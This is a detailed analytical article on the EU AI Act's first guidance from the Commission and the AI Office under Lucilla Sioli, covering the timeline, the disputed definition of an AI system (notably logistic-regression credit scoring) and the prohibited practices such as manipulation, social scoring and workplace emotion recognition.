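# Lucilla Sioli and the EU AI Office's first AI Act guidance: the AI system definition, prohibited practices, AI literacy and the AI Pact

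## Sioli, the AI Office and the rules that applied from February 2025

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later. The first provisions, which applied from 2 February 2025, defined the software that the Act covers, banned certain uses of AI, and required organisations to see to their staff's AI literacy (the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way). Within days, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the definition and the bans. The Commission's AI Office prepared them. Lucilla Sioli directed the office, which is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department.

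### Sioli and her office

Sioli is an economist with doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and she has been a Commission official since 1997. Before the AI Office existed and she took on the job of applying the AI Act, she was DG CONNECT's director for AI and digital industry. That post made her responsible for AI policy, including the Act, according to the biography accompanying *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a webinar she gave for the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin.

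The Commission announced Sioli's appointment on 29 May 2024. According to Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, the new Office was largely a reorganisation of an existing AI unit. The changes took effect on 16 June. The Commission planned a staff of 140, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. Its page about the Office lists more than 125 staff, in six units with two advisers. Kilian Gross took charge of the regulatory unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

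Regulation is only part of what Sioli runs. In CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), the transcript of an interview at a Washington think tank, she said that "at least three, four units out of six" work on policy, research funding and innovation. People ask her about the guidelines because of her position, but they are acts of the Commission as a body and have no individual author.

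She appears to still hold the post. The latest dated report that names her as director is ITnation's *The EU AI Act, unpacked* (2026), on an event at the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce on 20 January 2026. No announcement of a successor had been found by early December 2026.

### Four tiers, and why the bans came first

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* web page outlines. Prohibited practices are at the top, with a risk the Commission calls unacceptable. High-risk systems come next. They include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in transport or surgical robots. Companies may sell these systems if the systems meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Limited-risk systems are mostly subject to transparency rules; for example, chatbot users must be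 told that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else falls under minimal or no risk.

A system's tier depends on how people use it. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions, and treats it as high-risk in other settings. Minimal-risk systems are still AI systems under the Act, so the literacy duty of February 2025 applied to companies that made or used them, although ITnation describes low-risk applications as outside the law. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, have separate rules alongside the four tiers.

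The AI system definition, the literacy duty and the bans all applied from February 2025 because the legislators set the same early date for the Act's first two chapters. The definition (Article 3) and the literacy duty (Article 4) are in the first chapter, and the bans (Article 5) make up the second. According to recital 179, the bans were to apply before the enforcement system was complete because the risk was unacceptable, and partly because they could already matter in other proceedings, such as civil suits. The definition had to apply at the same time, since Article 5 bans practices only where they involve an AI system. The recital gives no separate reason for the literacy duty, which seems to have come early because it is in the first chapter.

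The bans also needed less preparation than the high-risk rules, because companies don't need technical standards to stop a practice. Sioli told CSIS that the high-risk rules rely on technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and that most companies would assess their own systems against them.

For the first six months, though, nobody could impose the Act's fines for a banned practice. The law firm alert *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* (Paul, Weiss, 2025) pointed out that the penalty rules applied only from 2 August 2025. Member states had until the same day to name their market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check compliance. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models followed a year later, on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI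 Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives that date as the start of enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities. Legally, though, a national authority could have acted against a banned practice before then, provided its country had set one up.

The timetable changed once more with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over Annex I, the list of products under EU safety law, delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council undertook on 13 May to accept Parliament's position, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force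 on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply. It delayed those rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities and assessment systems, which had made compliance costlier than legislators expected.

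| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definition of an AI system, literacy duty, the original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; fines for banned practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
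| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

### How the Commission made the guidelines, and what force they have

Article 96(1) of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the law in practice, including on the bans (point (b)) and the definition of an AI system (point (f)). The article sets no deadline for either. The AI Office held a public consultation on both subjects from 13 November to 11 December 2024. That left it less than eight weeks to finish the guidelines before the bans applied.

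The Commission published both sets of guidelines as approved drafts before formally adopting them. On 4 February 2025 it approved the draft guidelines on the bans in the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), and two days later it approved the draft on the definition. Formal adoption was still to come, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* (2025). It came on 29 July 2025, the date on the final version of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines on the bans have been available in all the EU's official languages since the same day, according to *Prohibited practices* by Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Companies therefore worked for nearly six months from texts that the Commission had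 endorsed but not yet adopted.

The wait changed little legally, because even the adopted guidelines are not binding. The European Commission said in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), its announcement of the guidance on the bans, that authoritative interpretation is reserved for the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company can therefore follow the guidelines and still lose in court, and departing from them is not in itself illegal. Paul, Weiss still expected authorities and courts to find them persuasive. That seems right, because a national official with a new law and no case law will probably start from the Commission's reading.

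The law firm Reed Smith, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, found the definition guidelines useful but complained that they lacked the practical "grip" an organisation needs to judge its own case with certainty. The European Commission promised in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update them as practical experience and new questions come in. It also intends to revisit the guidelines on the bans in light of enforcement and court rulings. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the February 2025 guidelines do not cover the bans that the Omnibus added.

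### Two days late

The Commission aimed to publish its guidelines before the bans applied on 2 February 2025. A few days before that date, Ella Jakubowska, head of policy at the digital rights network EDRi, told Euronews, "It is really worrying that interpretive guidelines still have not been published" (Kroet, 2025, *EU lacks guidance on AI prohibitions, as rules start to apply*). She hoped the delay was not a sign of how the EU would enforce the Act. A Commission spokesperson replied that the aim was to publish in time for 2 February. On Monday 3 February, Agence Europe's *First rules of AI Act come into force* (2025) noted that the guidelines should have coincided with the first rules. The Commission published the guidance on the bans on 4 February and the guidance on the definition on 6 February.

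The main problem was the lack of lead time. A company unsure whether its product was lawful could not read the Commission's view and change the product in time for 2 February. Publication on the Friday before would hardly have solved this. The two-day delay itself was minor, particularly as fines were still six months away.

Later events gave more support to Jakubowska's other complaint, that national supervision was "a bit of a patchwork", with little known in several countries about who would oversee the rules. Eighteen months later, EU legislators cited late national arrangements as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had also called the AI Office "massively understaffed". Biometric Update's *EU ban on ‘unacceptable’ AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* (2025) linked his remark to worries about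 whether the guidance would arrive on time. That winter the Office was also running talks with around 1,000 participants on a code of practice for general-purpose models. That may help explain the delay, though the Commission did not give this reason in its answer to Euronews.

### What Sioli has said in public

Sioli's webinar for the IIEA, a Dublin institute, was published in February 2025, closer to the start of the first rules than any of her other talks. It was about enforcement, and the IIEA summarises it as an account of how the framework would work in practice, particularly the AI Office's role in keeping regulators consistent across sectors and member states. The summary doesn't quote Sioli, so it shows her theme but not her wording.

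The theme made sense because of how the Act divides enforcement. National authorities enforce the bans in most cases, while the AI Office's strongest powers concern general-purpose models. The minister Elisabeth Margue told the audience at the January 2026 event that Luxembourg alone has ten agencies involved in enforcement. With 27 countries organising themselves separately, they could easily treat the same product differently, and non-binding guidelines are one of the few tools the Commission has to counter that.

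Sioli gave her fullest statement on record in an August 2025 interview with CSIS. She spoke briefly about the bans, saying that the EU prohibits "a very limited number of uses of artificial intelligence" and that those provisions had applied since February. She conceded that the staggered dates "may appear a little bit complicated". Asked about a delay to the high-risk rules, she said that companies wanted one because they doubted the standards would be ready, that the Commission was still assessing this, and that any new date would need the agreement of Parliament and Council. The Commission proposed a delay within three months.

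She was more specific about enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. She said that companies that sign the voluntary code of practice give the Office something like a checklist. Those that decline must still obey the law and prove it some other way, and "we will have to ask more questions". She described this as a different sort of conversation and denied that it was unfriendly. These remarks can't easily be read as a policy on the bans, because other authorities mostly enforce those and no such code exists for them.

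Sioli spent much of the interview defending the Act against the charge of overregulation. She estimated that 90 percent of the AI market is "not regulated", pointed to the exemption for research and development, and argued that the likely alternative to one AI Act was 27 national ones. She gave no source for the 90 percent figure, which fits the high-risk requirements and the bans better than the Act as a whole, since the literacy duty was never confined to risky systems. Data protection and consumer law also apply whatever a system's risk tier.

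Her central argument is that regulation serves innovation, because rules create trust and trust brings adoption. She repeated it in Luxembourg, where, according to ITnation, she said "We want users to use AI" and added that many organisations would struggle to trust the technology without a legal framework. The argument is plausible, but her evidence for it is thin. To show that the Act does not deter investors, she cited more than 76 expressions of interest in building AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. But these were not commitments, and the projects come with public money, so they are weak evidence of how the Act affects private investment.

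The definition of an AI system does not come up in the CSIS transcript, and the published accounts of the Dublin and Luxembourg talks contain no statement by Sioli on it. The public explanation of how AI systems differ from ordinary software is therefore the one in the Commission's guidelines.

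## What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and works out from its input how to generate outputs that can affect its surroundings. The bans, the high-risk rules and the literacy duty do not apply to software outside that definition, however harmful it might be. The European Commission splits the definition into seven elements in its guidelines, C(2025) 5053.

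| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | Anything that computes, including quantum and biological computers |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Necessary: some independence from human control |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional: learning while in use |
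| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode, or that arise from training data or use |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Necessary: the feature that separates AI from other software |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories; a recommendation that takes effect automatically becomes a decision |
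| Environment | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects, such as a robot arm, or on digital spaces |

Most of these elements exclude very few systems. Villalobos-Quesada points out in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* that tax calculators and appointment schedulers that follow only human-written rules also run on machines, have objectives and produce outputs with effects. The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition but requires little of it. A program that waits for someone to type in data still has autonomy if it then generates the output by itself. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand clearly lack autonomy.

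That leaves inference to do nearly all the work.

### Inference when building and when using a system

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data. The Act uses the term more broadly. Recital 12, part of the law's explanatory preamble, also includes a system's capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly happens during development. The Commission therefore distinguishes a building phase, before deployment, from a use phase, after it. An element of the definition can be present in one phase and absent in the other. The law firm Reed Smith takes this to mean that each mandatory element must appear in at least one phase.

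While developers build an email spam filter, it learns patterns from messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. Once in use, it may apply those patterns to new messages without learning anything more. It is still an AI system, because the inference took place during the building phase and adaptiveness is optional.

Recital 12 lists two families of AI technique. The spam filter belongs to the first, machine learning, in which a system learns from data. In the second, logic- and knowledge-based methods, people encode facts and rules, and the system draws conclusions from them. The Commission's example is the early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which developers encoded the knowledge of a range of doctors and the program reasoned from a patient's symptoms to a conclusion.

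This second family is hard to separate from ordinary software. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but people also write an expert system's rules. The Commission seems to reason that an expert system combines its rules to reach a conclusion about a new case, while ordinary software carries out fixed instructions. But its examples make this distinction less clear. Paragraph 39 includes sorting, searching and matching among the operations that logic-based AI may use, while paragraph 46 excludes databases that sort and filter. Paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", with no explanation of how they differ from the medical expert systems that paragraph 39 counts as AI.

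### The four exclusions

The Commission excludes four groups of systems from the definition, though it accepts that some of them can infer "in a narrow manner". One is basic data processing, such as a database query for everyone who bought a product last month, or a sales dashboard that charts revenue but doesn't recommend what to promote. Another is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. A third is simple prediction systems, which produce baselines, such as a forecast that a share price will equal its historical average.

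Aids to mathematical optimisation are an unusual exclusion because they can contain machine learning. The Commission's examples include a model that approximates cloud physics to speed up a weather simulation and one that predicts network traffic to help a satellite system allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes them because they improve computational performance and do not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

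The guidelines' example of simple prediction is a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. This program falls outside the definition of an AI system because a person wrote the whole rule. A neural network trained on years of temperature, pressure and wind records meets the definition because training derived its forecasting rule from the data.

There is a forecast between these two that is much harder to place:

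$$\hat{T} = w_1T_1 + w_2T_2 + \dots + w_7T_7$$

Here each $T$ is one day's temperature and each $w$ is the weight it gets. If every weight is 1/7, the formula is the weekly average. If a computer instead picks the weights that would have best predicted past temperatures, the formula is a linear regression. Once the weights are set, the arithmetic is the same in both cases. Recital 12 suggests that the regression is AI, since its model comes from data. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines seems to suggest that it is not.

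The Commission's general test for simple prediction doesn't help, because it is based on performance. Paragraph 49 excludes all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Taken literally, this would exclude from the law a neural network that forecasts no better than the weekly average. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties called performance an "excuse" for leaving techniques out, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (ICCL, 2025).

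### Credit scores and paragraph 42

The regression problem matters most for lending. Logistic regression estimates the probability $p$ that a borrower will default:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b)}}$$

The $x$ values are facts about the borrower, such as income or the number of late payments. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to past loans. The Act lists the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, but only an AI system can be high-risk. EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) says that credit scores rest mostly on traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. Excluding regression from the definition could therefore take much of the credit-scoring industry out of the high-risk rules. It would also matter for life and health insurers, which use these methods for underwriting, according to the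 law-firm analysis *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025).

Banks had sought this exclusion since negotiations on the Act began. In December 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had told member states it considered regression techniques AI. On 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that a last-minute dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression was delaying the guidelines. They came out the next day, and Bertuzzi (2025) read them as excluding logistic regression, as the banks had asked. The leasing industry's association, Leaseurope, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission to a narrower interpretation, but concedes that the text can still be read in different ways.

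Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission says this is because those models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. It adds that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

The second half of the paragraph supports reading this as an exclusion of regression itself. Regression has been in use for many years, whereas machine-learning tools that speed up other calculations are mostly newer, so the remark about long use fits regression better. The history also supports this reading, because after an internal fight about credit scoring, the Commission would have had little reason to name logistic regression if it meant only to exclude software that makes regression run faster.

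The wording of the first half supports the opposite view, that a regression credit score can still be AI. It excludes systems that accelerate a method, as the weather and satellite models in the examples that follow do. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude tools for computing regressions, not the regressions themselves. ICCL reaches the same conclusion from paragraph 45, which contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its decision-making model. ICCL thinks using logistic regression to decide who gets a public benefit involves adjusting the decision-making model.

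The exclusion is even harder to reconcile with Recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". In paragraph 42 the Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but denies that they transcend basic data processing. As ICCL argues, this contradicts the recital. The denial also fits badly with paragraph 46, which describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, whereas a regression learns its weights.

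The Commission probably meant to give the banks what they wanted. But the Act better supports the view that regression can be AI, and a court would start from the Act. A bank that treats paragraph 42 as an exemption is taking a real legal risk.

### Two scorecards that are nearly the same

A credit scorecard is more than its final formula, so a clear answer about regression would not settle every credit score. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a 2026 paper by Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, grades systems by how much the data shape them. At level 0, people write the whole rule. At level 1, data determine the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2, data also determine the choice among options that people listed in advance, such as which variables to include. At level 3,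 data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree. At level 4, a neural network also learns the features it uses.

The researchers then built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, both with logistic regression as the final step. For the first, a decision-tree algorithm split income and other variables into bands, and an automated procedure chose which variables to keep. For the second, people set the bands and chose the variables by hand, with the help of statistics. The first scorecard reached level 3 and the second reached only level 1.

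The automated and manual scorecards gave almost the same results. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the automated scorecard got 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502. The points they gave a borrower for past payments 30 to 59 days late never differed by more than one. In Poretschkin's analysis, levels 3 and 4 can infer, but it is unclear whether levels 1 and 2 can. So a bank could have one scorecard that the Act covers and another that it may not, and customers would hardly notice which was used.

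Staff could even move a scorecard from one side of the definition to the other by editing its bands. Merging two similar income bands would keep the structure built from data, but replacing all the bands with hand-drawn ones would remove it. The near-tie in performance also counts against the test in paragraph 49. If plain logistic regression is a "basic statistical learning rule", then such a rule could also achieve the automated scorecard's performance, and the scorecard would fall outside the definition despite its level of performance.

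The dataset was smaller than those lenders typically use, and the scale does not cover logic-based systems. Still, the experiment shows that an assessor can't tell whether a system is AI just from its use of logistic regression. The assessor has to look at how the people and the data produced the whole system.

Villalobos-Quesada applied the AI system definition to SPIDeRR, a medical tool that uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose its variables, a computer fitted the weights, and the model stays fixed after that. She found inference during development but very little in use, and reached no firm conclusion on whether the tool is an AI system. She doubted its autonomy partly because it acts only when a patient or doctor submits answers, but paragraph 18 of the guidelines accepts systems that need manual input.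 Under the Commission's approach, SPIDeRR therefore looks like an AI system unless paragraph 41 or 42 excludes it.

In November 2025 ECB Banking Supervision also noted that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. In an opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) asked for an express exclusion of linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. It suggested adding this to the Act and to the definition guidelines, citing paragraph 42 of the guidelines. It argued that people can fully explain these models through a small, stable set of parameters, and that banks are already closely supervised in their use of them. It did not want the exclusion to cover regressions inside more complex AI systems.

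That argument is better than the one about the technique's age, but it concerns risk. A model that is easy to explain can still have derived its weights from data, which is what matters under the definition.

### Chess, search and the capacity to adjust

The guidelines have a similar problem with chess programs. Paragraph 39 includes "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI. Paragraph 48 then excludes, as a classical heuristic, a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm, which is a search method. The program looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, and scores the resulting positions with a human-written formula, such as a count of the pieces. It then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program.

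The Commission excludes the chess program because it can assess positions without first learning from data, but the medical expert systems that the Commission includes don't need to learn from data first either. It is hard to separate the two by saying that the chess program only applies fixed rules while an expert system reasons from knowledge, because nobody wrote down the move that the program plays. The program derives the move from a symbolic description of the game, which is close to how recital 12 describes logic-based AI.

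Classifying a chess program as an AI system has little practical effect, but developers can use the same kind of search to schedule staff or allocate places in a public programme, where the classification could determine whether high-risk rules apply.

The guidelines may also be inconsistent about adaptiveness. Paragraph 23 makes it optional, but paragraph 41 explains the exclusions by the systems' "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". If adjusting output means learning while in use, paragraph 41 makes adaptiveness a requirement and would exclude a spam filter that has stopped learning. The phrase may only mean that a system responds to each input in a way that people did not fully specify. That reading would include the spam filter, but a regression with fitted weights also does this to some degree.

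The ambiguity has practical effects. Leaseurope treats adaptiveness as a feature of "genuine" AI systems and argues for excluding logistic regression models partly because they do not change after deployment. Paragraph 23 rules out that argument on its own, since many neural networks do not change after deployment either.

### CAIDP Europe's alternative and the Commission's defence

Some critics wanted a definition that relied less on technique. CAIDP Europe, the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed its own in response to the AI Office's consultation. It would cover any machine-based system whose outputs, such as forecasts, synthetic content or decisions, can affect its surroundings and "may mimic human behaviour". The proposed definition omits inference, and CAIDP Europe wanted the guidelines to recognise that systems with "zero autonomy" also count. It also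 asked for a clear distinction between simple software and AI that affects safety or rights, and for language that does not attribute personality to machines.

The Commission could not have adopted this definition, because guidelines cannot change Article 3(1), which requires both autonomy and inference. Without those two elements, the definition would also cover the weekly temperature average. But CAIDP Europe has a point about effects, because the two credit scorecards treat borrowers almost identically, yet the Act may protect only some of them. Its complaint about language is also partly justified, because paragraph 45 depends on whether a system adjusts its model "in an intelligent way", a phrase the Commission never explains.

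The Commission's defence is that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. Paragraph 6 calls for an assessment of each system's specific characteristics, and paragraph 62 rules out automatic determinations and exhaustive lists. This is reasonable for a law that has to cover techniques not yet invented. It is a less convincing answer to the criticisms above, because paragraphs 42 and 49 state categorically that the systems they describe "fall outside the scope". If paragraph 62 takes precedence, a bank has to examine its own scorecard before it can rely on paragraph 42.

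Villalobos-Quesada argues that the uncertainty created by case-by-case assessment may encourage overly cautious readings of the definition. She reports that her research group has already observed such readings, and that a Dutch NGO has advised organisations to err on the side of caution. She also worries that national authorities will classify the same product differently.

### No revision and no ruling

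The European Commission did not revise the numbered paragraphs of its draft guidelines in response to criticism. Those in the draft of 6 February 2025 are the same as those adopted on 29 July, including the misspelling "anomality".

The definition has been just as stable since. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, repeat Article 3(1) word for word and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for its meaning. Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, complained in its response to the Digital Omnibus on AI that the "unchanged definition" remained a major source of uncertainty. Villalobos-Quesada, in a paper published in September 2026, after the Omnibus became law, uses the same wording and still calls for clearer guidance.

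The Court of Justice could settle what counts as an AI system, but it may not do so in its first two AI Act cases, both from the Sofia District Court. The first question in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) is whether Article 86 entitles a mobile phone customer to know how automated invoices were produced. Case C-245/25 is more directly about the definition. According to EU Law Radar, the Bulgarian court asks whether software that helps an expert prepare a report for a trial is a high-risk AI system, which it can be only if it is an AI system. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither case can succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least for now. Neither had produced a known ruling on Article 3(1) by early December 2026.

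## Which AI practices are prohibited

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices, and the Digital Omnibus added two in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cover the first eight in more than 130 pages.

| Article 5(1) | What the Act bans | Built-in exception |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | None |
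| (b) Exploitation | Distorting behaviour in the same harmful way by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | None |
| (c) Social scoring | Scores for behaviour or personality that lead to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | None |
| (d) Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
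| (e) Face scraping | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
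| (h) Live biometric identification | Police use of real-time remote identification in public spaces | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of specific threats, under strict conditions |

Seven of the eight bans cover selling an AI system, putting it into service and using it, while the ban on live identification covers only use. Most systems allowed under an exception to a ban are high-risk.

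The Act as a whole also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on products not yet on the market. A company that sells the same face recognition system to the police and to an intelligence service can't rely on the national security exclusion. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a provider from Article 5 either.

### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

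The ban on manipulation has four conditions, and a practice must meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
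4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too briefly for a viewer to notice, work below conscious awareness. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, for example by tailoring messages to individual weaknesses. They count even if the person notices them but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

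A video app that hides images in its clips breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if the images also distort people's decisions and make significant harm likely. Recital 29 describes such harm as a sufficiently important effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. It also protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, such as advertising.

The Commission considers persuasion lawful when it lets people make an informed decision. To do that, they need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. Persuasion can appeal to emotion as long as people can still judge for themselves.

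Suppose a lender's chatbot recommends a loan. If it sets out the cost and the alternatives, it is persuading, however friendly its tone. If it has learned that a customer panics at deadlines, and uses a false deadline to get them to sign for a loan they can't repay, it probably meets all four conditions. Using the same tactic to sell socks would not meet the condition of significant harm, although consumer law may still forbid it.

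The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading and aggressive selling, to interpret "material distortion". Under that directive, an authority only has to show that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer, not that it changed a consumer's choice. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the directive and replace it with a regulation.

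### Social scoring by public bodies and private firms

Social scoring means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Article 5(1)(c) bans it if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

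The ban on social scoring could cover a public authority that scores recipients of a household allowance for fraud risk, depending on what data it uses and how it treats them. If it uses their past declarations to choose whose papers to check, the context is probably related and the treatment proportionate. If it adds data about their social lives from online platforms, that data comes from an unrelated context. If it uses only allowance records but stops payments to everyone who once filed a form late, the context is related but the treatment looks disproportionate.

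The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act limited the ban on social scoring to public authorities and those acting for them. The final text has no such limit, and recital 31 refers to scoring by "public or private actors" because both can exclude people unfairly. A life insurer, for instance, could break the rule by getting a customer's spending data from a bank and using it to refuse cover or raise the premium.

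Ordinary credit scoring remains lawful. The European Commission treats it and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, unless a particular system also meets the conditions for banned social scoring. The dispute over logistic regression also affects credit scoring, because neither the ban nor the high-risk rules apply to a scorecard that is not an AI system.

### Emotion recognition in a call centre

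Recital 44 gives two main reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education. The science is doubtful because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Employees and students are also in a weak position to object.

In the Commission's call-centre example, a company may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. It may use the same technology to detect anger or impatience in customers, for instance to help staff deal with a difficult call. The ban does not cover customers because they are not at their workplace. But the customer system is still high-risk, and since August 2026 the company has had to tell customers about it.

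The two uses are hard to separate because a call records both voices. To stay within the law, a company would have to analyse only the customer's channel and avoid using the results to judge the employee. Ranking staff by how angry their customers sound would not directly infer employees' emotions, but it would come close to the monitoring that the ban is meant to prevent.

If the call centre also answers customers by chat, the ban doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood from the words they type, because those words aren't biometric data (data about physical or behavioural characteristics). The ban does cover software that infers mood from typing rhythm, which is biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission takes that requirement from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, and recital 44 supports it.

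A product that transcribes calls and then scores the transcript is harder to classify. It infers from words, which suggests that it is lawful, but it gets those words from a voice recording. The difference between monitoring voice and monitoring text may be slight for an employee.

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Medical use means treatment or diagnosis with approved medical devices, and excludes general monitoring of stress or burnout at work. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't invoke it to justify a system for preventing theft. Fatigue and pain are not emotions under recital 18, so a system that warns tired drivers needs no exception. Systems that qualify for an exception must still comply with data protection and employment law.

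The guidelines also accept emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results do not reach human resources staff or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. This is a generous reading, since Article 5(1)(f) contains no training exception. An employee may also find it difficult to check who receives the results.

### Chatbots and other general-purpose systems

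The bans apply to general-purpose systems as well as products built for a single task. Offering a chatbot through a website or a programming interface counts as placing it on the market, even if it is free. According to the European Commission, providers must not release a system if it is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way, or if customers are reasonably likely to use it for a banned practice.

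To prevent manipulation, a chatbot provider should build in safeguards, test the chatbot's design for safety, give users information and control, and restrict harmful uses. These measures have to be effective and verifiable, but only to the extent that misuse is foreseeable and prevention is feasible and proportionate. The provider should also exclude banned uses in its contract terms.

A provider can do less about a ban that depends on where a customer uses the system. The provider of a general-purpose model that can recognise emotions may not know whether a customer is a hospital, a game studio or an employer monitoring staff. The Commission therefore expects the provider to rely mainly on contract terms and instructions, and to act if it learns of misuse, but does not expect general monitoring of customers.

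Deployers must not use a system in a banned way or bypass its safeguards. An employer that tracks staff emotions with a general-purpose system breaks the law whether or not the provider's contract forbade it. The deployer is normally the company, not the employee who operates the software for it. People acting in a purely personal capacity have no deployer duties, but the Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal.

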